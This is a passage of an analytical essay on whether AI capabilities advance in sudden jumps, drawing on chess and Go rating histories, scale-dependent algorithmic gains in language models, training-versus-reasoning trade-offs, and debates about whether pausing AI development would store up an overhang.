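It also takes time to build that much hardware. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each further tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the time needed to get it. If OpenAI's stock of computing power kept growing by a factor of 2.2 per year, it would include a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. The estimate applies mainly to a company's total stock, so a company could still enlarge a single training run quickly by taking chips from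 other work.

### Were there jumps in chess?

AI Impacts looked for jumps in the rating of the best program on the Swedish list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. At the long-run rate of about 50 points per year, a ten-year jump would put a program about 500 points above the trend. It found no jump that large, and the only one it considered notable was a four-year jump in 2008.

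The 2008 jump on the Swedish list came from better software and probably also from faster hardware. The list's organisers moved some programs to a much faster computer at the same time as Deep Rybka 3 replaced an earlier version of Rybka as the top program. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, Grace compared the Swedish list with two others that had not changed their hardware. Both also jumped, so Rybka itself had improved. But the jump on the Swedish list was larger by about 120 points, which is how much the average program on that list gained at the time. The faster computer probably accounts for this difference.

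The study is good evidence that no new idea in commercial chess software during this period produced a gain equal to ten years of progress. It is little help in judging the effect of sudden increases in spending, because the organisers ran the programs on standard hardware, which excluded machines like Deep Blue. Its data also end two years before Stockfish adopted a neural network.

Even a large jump might not take a program through the whole range of human ability. Grace (2015) points out in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* that chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating Kasparov, and backgammon programs took about two. A reader objected that the gap between a beginner and a champion comes largely from training at the game. If so, the slow progress in chess may not show how long AI would take to cross the range of general human intelligence.

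Grace also gave a reason why general AI might progress faster. Chess programs gained 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware, but a doubling of human brain size might be worth about 300. The estimate has three steps:

1. The standard deviation of brain size is about 10 per cent, so a doubling is about 7 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale.
2. Brain size has a correlation of about one third with intelligence, so this corresponds to about 2 standard deviations of intelligence.
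3. One standard deviation in chess skill is about 300 points. If intelligence accounts for about half of the effect, 2 standard deviations of intelligence add about 300 points.

Grace calls this a very rough calculation. It extends a weak correlation among people far beyond the range of real brains, and the correlation doesn't necessarily mean that larger brains cause better play. The figure for chess also depends on the budget. Doubling Houdini's smallest budget added 303 points, about the same as the estimate for brains.

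### Yudkowsky and Christiano

Yudkowsky takes AlphaGo as evidence that a new algorithm can break a trend. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes him as writing that AlphaGo contained "a very small amount of innovation relative to previous AI technology" and yet broke the trend in Go. He argues that a program with 19 of the 20 crucial ideas need not have 95 per cent of the ability of a program with all 20. Performance could therefore jump even if the technology developed in small steps.

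Fibre-optic cables are an example outside AI. According to Jeffrey Heninger's *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023), most new generations of cable needed one important change, but the fourth needed three that only worked together. It therefore arrived late, and progress was then unusually fast.

AlphaGo fits this pattern less well. In DeepMind's tests, even with any one of its three main parts removed or simplified, AlphaGo was still stronger than Crazy Stone. A team with only some of AlphaGo's ideas would have had a better program than its rivals. Issawiki asks how many other designs DeepMind tried and how good the second best was. The tests don't answer these questions, because DeepMind ran them on cut-down versions of a finished program.

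Issawiki also raises the question of whether Go would have shown a jump if people had had an economic reason to improve the programs earlier. This is the most important objection to using AlphaGo as a guide to AI in general. Small teams had built most of the earlier Go programs, so some improvements may have been available for years before a company paid for them. AI companies now spend enormous sums looking for such improvements, which makes it less likely that everyone has missed a cheap one.

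Christiano drew nearly the opposite lesson from chess. He estimated that a project in 1995 with chess software from twenty years later could have won that year's championship with about one-fiftieth of the winner's computation. A rival with fifty times as much computation as the project could therefore have kept up. If software had improved at a steady rate, each year of progress would have reduced the computation needed by a factor of only about 1.2, so a project one year ahead in software would have had a small advantage.

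A factor of fifty, or about 5.6 doublings, is still large when both sides have the same hardware. At 84 Elo points per doubling, the rate from the second Belle experiment, the project would have been about 470 points stronger and scored about 94 per cent. Christiano also acknowledged that Deep Blue would have given a much more extreme ratio than the 1995 champion did.

Another participant in the discussion argued that the chess results might support a much larger role for software. A fixed chess program needs exponentially more computation to keep improving at a steady rate. If general abilities work the same way, an old method might need hardware more than twenty orders of magnitude faster to match a new one. The earlier estimates that GnuGo would need at least 25 million times as much computation to match AlphaGo show how such gaps can arise.

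Both arguments can be right because they are based on measuring software at different levels of play, as Christiano's shrinking and enlarging matches are. Better software gives a project a modest advantage if it only makes it cheaper to do what rivals can already do, but an enormous one if it lets the project do something valuable that rivals could not afford at any realistic budget.

The economist Robin Hanson raises a different objection. According to Issawiki's summary, he regards Go as a narrow task, whereas running a city or a country requires many skills. If general ability is the average of 100 skills, a new method that adds 500 points to one of them raises the average by only 5 points. If the breakthroughs come at different times, general ability rises smoothly even though every skill jumps. This argument fails if one method improves most of the skills at once. Language models come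 closer to that case than game programs do, because a single network performs many tasks.

### Methods that gain more at larger scale

Language models can also show whether an algorithm's advantage depends on the computing budget. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared old and new ways of training these models. Their measure, the *compute-equivalent gain*, is the factor by which a new method reduces the training computation needed to match an old one. If the old method uses an amount C of computation, the new one needs C/f(C), where f(C) is the gain. If an improvement is equally useful at every scale, f is constant.

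Most of the improvements tested were of this kind, and few of them cut the computation by more than half. Their gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from changing to a new network design, gives a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together cut the computation by a factor of only 7.9.

The design change itself behaved differently. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and *LSTMs*, an older kind of network that reads text in order and carries a running memory. They measured each network's *loss*, which is lower when it predicts text better. Transformers had a larger advantage at lower losses, which take more computation to reach:

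| Comparison | Gain from the transformer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Higher target loss | 7.9 | Measured |
| Lower target loss | 29 | Measured |
| Computing budgets of 2017 | About 77 | Extrapolated |
| Computing budgets of 2023 | 352 | Extrapolated |

The last row uses an early version of the transformer and the others a modern one, so the numbers don't form a single curve.

An advantage grows in this way when the two losses fall at different rates. If the old method's avoidable loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.06) and the new method's in proportion to C^(−0.08), the new method needs computation proportional to C^(0.06/0.08), or C^0.75, to match the old one at budget C. It therefore reduces the computation needed by a factor proportional to C^0.25, which increases tenfold whenever C increases 10,000-fold. In the example with methods A and B, B's advantage in computation also grows with the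 budget. But Gundlach and colleagues found no crossover between LSTMs and transformers, because the transformer was already better at the smallest scale they compared.

They identified another gain that depends on scale. Developers have to divide training computation between a larger network and more text. An influential rule from 2020 favoured larger networks, but researchers showed in 2022 that the two should grow in equal proportion. The rules give similar results at small scales but diverge at larger ones, and later work attributed the mistake partly to the small size of the models used to derive the original rule. Correcting it gave a gain of about 3.7 times at 2023 budgets, if developers had been following the old rule.

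On a logarithmic scale, these two changes together account for 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold total gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for 2012 to 2023. This total is much less certain than the experiments behind it. The transformers trained in those experiments had at most about 29 million adjustable numbers, and a small error in the measured rates becomes a large one when the rates are extrapolated to the budgets of 2023. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scales as carefully as transformers.

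An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, reached a different conclusion. It fitted statistical models to results from hundreds of language models and found little sign that algorithms had changed the rate at which loss falls with scale. It estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold over the same period. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that such estimates may confuse time with scale. Budgets for notable models grew about 4.1-fold per year, so a gain from using the same method at a larger scale can look like steady progress from new ideas. The same problem makes it hard to separate hardware from software in the chess records. Controlled experiments avoid this problem, but these experiments were small and leave a 6.5-fold difference between the two totals unexplained.

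The measured rate of progress also depends on which algorithm is used for comparison. In one of the paper's examples, a series of improved transformers of increasing size gains about 63 per cent in efficiency per year relative to LSTMs. Relative to ordinary transformers of the same size, the series has a constant twofold advantage, so its measured rate of progress is zero.

These figures allow a rough comparison with the 2008 jump in chess. At 4.1-fold growth per year, a factor of 77 equals about three years of growth in training budgets. If nobody had discovered the transformer until 2023, the factor of 352 would have equaled about four years. Including other software improvements in the trend would make both jumps smaller. By this measure, even the most important change in the study fell short of a ten-year jump, though a few years of progress at once could still matter a great deal.

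A method that is worse at small scales and better at large ones would be harder to notice. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such methods may exist and that researchers could miss them without enough computing power to test at large scales.

### Trading training for reasoning time

Jones found that a Hex program with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well. Developers of language models can make a similar trade-off with *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching from conventional to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in initial training, though each answer takes much more computation.

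*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that the best division of computing power between training and use is roughly even, as long as trading one for the other doesn't run into diminishing returns in either direction. Jones's exchange rate implies a similar split, with 54 per cent going to training. The best split is near half whenever a tenfold increase in one cuts the amount needed of the other to about a tenth.

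This exchange makes it easier to increase spending suddenly. A company has to finish a new training run before it can use the result, but it can give an existing model more time on the next question. It could therefore pay for unusually good answers to a few important problems, though it could not afford them for every user. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for text from AI models is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A company might have to take capacity from its customers to give one project much more reasoning time.

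Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, offer a theory of how training saves reasoning time. They assume that a checker can recognise a correct answer, as a proof checker can in mathematics. With unlimited time, even an untrained program can then try every possible answer until the checker accepts one, so training is useful because it shortens the search. Shannon's perfect chess player likewise needs no evaluation function, because it can search every line of play to the end of the game.

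Their starting point is an older theorem about a *universal solver*, a program that can solve any task of this kind. If A is the best specialised program for a task and takes time T_A, the universal solver takes at most

2^ℓ(A) · T_A,

where ℓ(A) is the length of A in bits. For a program of 100 bits, the factor is about 10³⁰. If past experience supplies 80 of those bits, the remaining factor is 2²⁰, or about a million. Achille and Soatto prove a more general version, in which the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the amount of information that the training data share with the solution.

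The theorem gives the best possible saving, which a real model may not reach, and many practical tasks have no reliable checker. But it supports the warning that a system with enough computation can raise its score by trying more answers without learning anything new. Achille and Soatto therefore recommend measuring success per unit of time or computation.

### Would a pause store up a jump?

Hippke's hardware overhang in chess was the extra strength that better software could have got from existing computers. In AI policy debates, "overhang" usually means something else. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines it as the extent to which leading companies could quickly improve their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more computing power for training. If a change in the rules allowed this, sudden spending would cause a jump in capability.

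Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 account of a debate about pausing AI, describes the concern that a pause could lead to a sudden jump in capability. A six-month ban on large training runs might slow research on algorithms a little, but chips would keep improving, and companies would rush to use all the new hardware when the ban ended. Progress that would have been spread over six months, with time to find and fix problems, would then happen all at once.

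The size of that step depends on what continues during the pause. Suppose capability rises by 100 points per year, half from hardware and half from better methods. If a two-year pause stops all work on methods but doesn't affect hardware, capability jumps by 100 points when the pause ends. Without the pause, it would have risen by 200 over those two years. If the pause also halves hardware progress, the jump is only 50.

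Real growth rates suggest a similar partial recovery. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips grows about 2.3-fold per year. At that rate, the total would be about 1.5 times as large after six months and about 64 times as large after five years. If companies used the same share of it as before for their largest training runs after five years, they would immediately make up about three years of the 4.1-fold annual growth in training budgets.

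Heninger doubts that such catch-up is common. He searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which something outside a technology stopped its progress, which then quickly returned to its old trend. The closest match was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939 because of the war, while engineers continued to develop jet engines for aircraft. From 1963, jet-powered cars broke the record repeatedly for two years, but the record did not quite return to its old trend before progress stopped again.

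He suggests three reasons for the lack of examples:

- Governments rarely lift a temporary ban completely. Biologists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and strict guidelines replaced the ban a year later.
- Investors and skilled workers leave a field that they think has no future, and the workers take longer to return.
- A ban reduces demand for the technology's inputs. AI companies are among the main buyers of advanced chips, so chips might improve more slowly without them.

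According to a reply on the AI Impacts blog, most other technologies were held back by a lack of research on the technology itself. AI may instead be limited by computing power, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause. Heninger's point about demand is also weaker if the ban covers only large training runs, because companies would still need chips to run their existing models. Sevilla's estimate suggests they would want more chips than they could get. The historical record is therefore a reason to doubt that full catch-up is normal, but it doesn't rule out an overhang in AI.

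Even if progress speeds up after a pause, the pause need not increase the danger. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a forum post, points out that the argument that it would depends on several other assumptions, including that the final step would be large enough to reach dangerous capabilities, and that researchers would have learned useful things about dangerous models by studying the weaker ones that the pause prevented.

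*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the problem mathematically. In the model, a company's computing power quadruples every year, and the speed of its research rises with the square root of the computing power it uses. Without a pause, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. If it pauses for a year at the start of this period, it resumes with four times the computing power and needs about 11 more months. The pause therefore delays the more advanced AI by about five months.

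The model has two kinds of danger. One builds up each month that a company has a model of a given capability, and the other comes with each advance to a stronger model. If nobody learns anything about safety during the pause, the company adds 0.028 to the total hazard by waiting but avoids 0.201 later, because it spends less time with each of the more dangerous models. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 70 per cent. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk instead, because the company spends it with a more dangerous model.

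In this model, the faster progress after an early pause makes development slightly safer. But Gan assumes that each advance is equally dangerous whether it happens quickly or slowly, and acknowledges that catching up could add risk if danger rises more than proportionally with speed. People who worry about overhang believe that it does, because researchers would have less time to study each model. Gan's model can be used to work out the consequences of either assumption, but not to test which is right. Its numbers come from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, not from measurements.

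Gan also reports the group's own warning that unused computing power could lead to very fast development after an international agreement ended. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the philosopher's views, adds that a ban could leave many competitors just below the permitted limit, ready to race when the ban ends.

A pause could also limit hardware. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed that manufacturers stop making chips that can train leading models and instead make *inference-only* chips, which can run existing models but can't efficiently train new ones. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes this as a way to enforce a pause of perhaps ten years. Companies would also have much less new training hardware when the pause ended, although they would still have their older chips unless the rules covered those too.

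Limits on training computation have another weakness if the best method depends on scale. A limit of 10⁸ nodes would hold method A to 2600 points but let method B reach 2800. A commenter on the same forum post proposed leaving a large margin of safety for new designs, since one that scaled very differently might be worrying with less than a hundredth of the computation. Gundlach and colleagues' results also point to an effect in the limits' favour, since researchers who cannot run large experiments may take longer to discover which designs do better at large scale.

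### How games differ from other problems

A chess or Go program can apply the game's fixed rules exactly, so when it looks twenty plies ahead, it computes the resulting position without error, though it may misjudge how good that position is. A program that plans in the real world has to predict what each action will do. If it predicts each step correctly 98 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get a fifty-step plan entirely right only about 36 per cent of the time. Searching more plans with the same faulty predictions won't correct those errors.

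Exact rules also let a program play unlimited training games. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself and learned the correct result of each. A system that learns to manage a company or do experiments has to wait for results, and somebody may have to decide whether they were good. More computing power may therefore help less than it does in games, or help only after people find another way to test the system's work.

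Jumps in capability are easier to define in games, where Elo ratings measure playing strength. Most other abilities have no comparable scale, and the choice of scale can make the same progress look smooth or sudden. For example, if a task requires twenty correct steps in a row, improving a system's accuracy on each step from 90 to 99 per cent raises its chance of finishing the task from 12 to 82 per cent. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict text, so their results don't show how suddenly a model might become able to do a particular job.

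Perfect play also limits how well a program can play a game, so a better method can't add much once programs are near that limit, even if people had overlooked it for a long time. Other tasks may have a much higher limit, or none that matters in practice, so a late discovery could improve performance more there than in chess.

Finally, a chess program's strength doesn't help it get faster computers or design better search methods. Strong programs do help train their successors, as Leela did for Stockfish, but people still make most of the design decisions. AI systems that do research could speed up the search for new algorithms. Gan's model includes this effect, with research running ten times as fast at the end of the 18 months as at the beginning for the same computing power. Progress could then accelerate without any single discovery causing a jump, and the history of game programs has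 no close equivalent.
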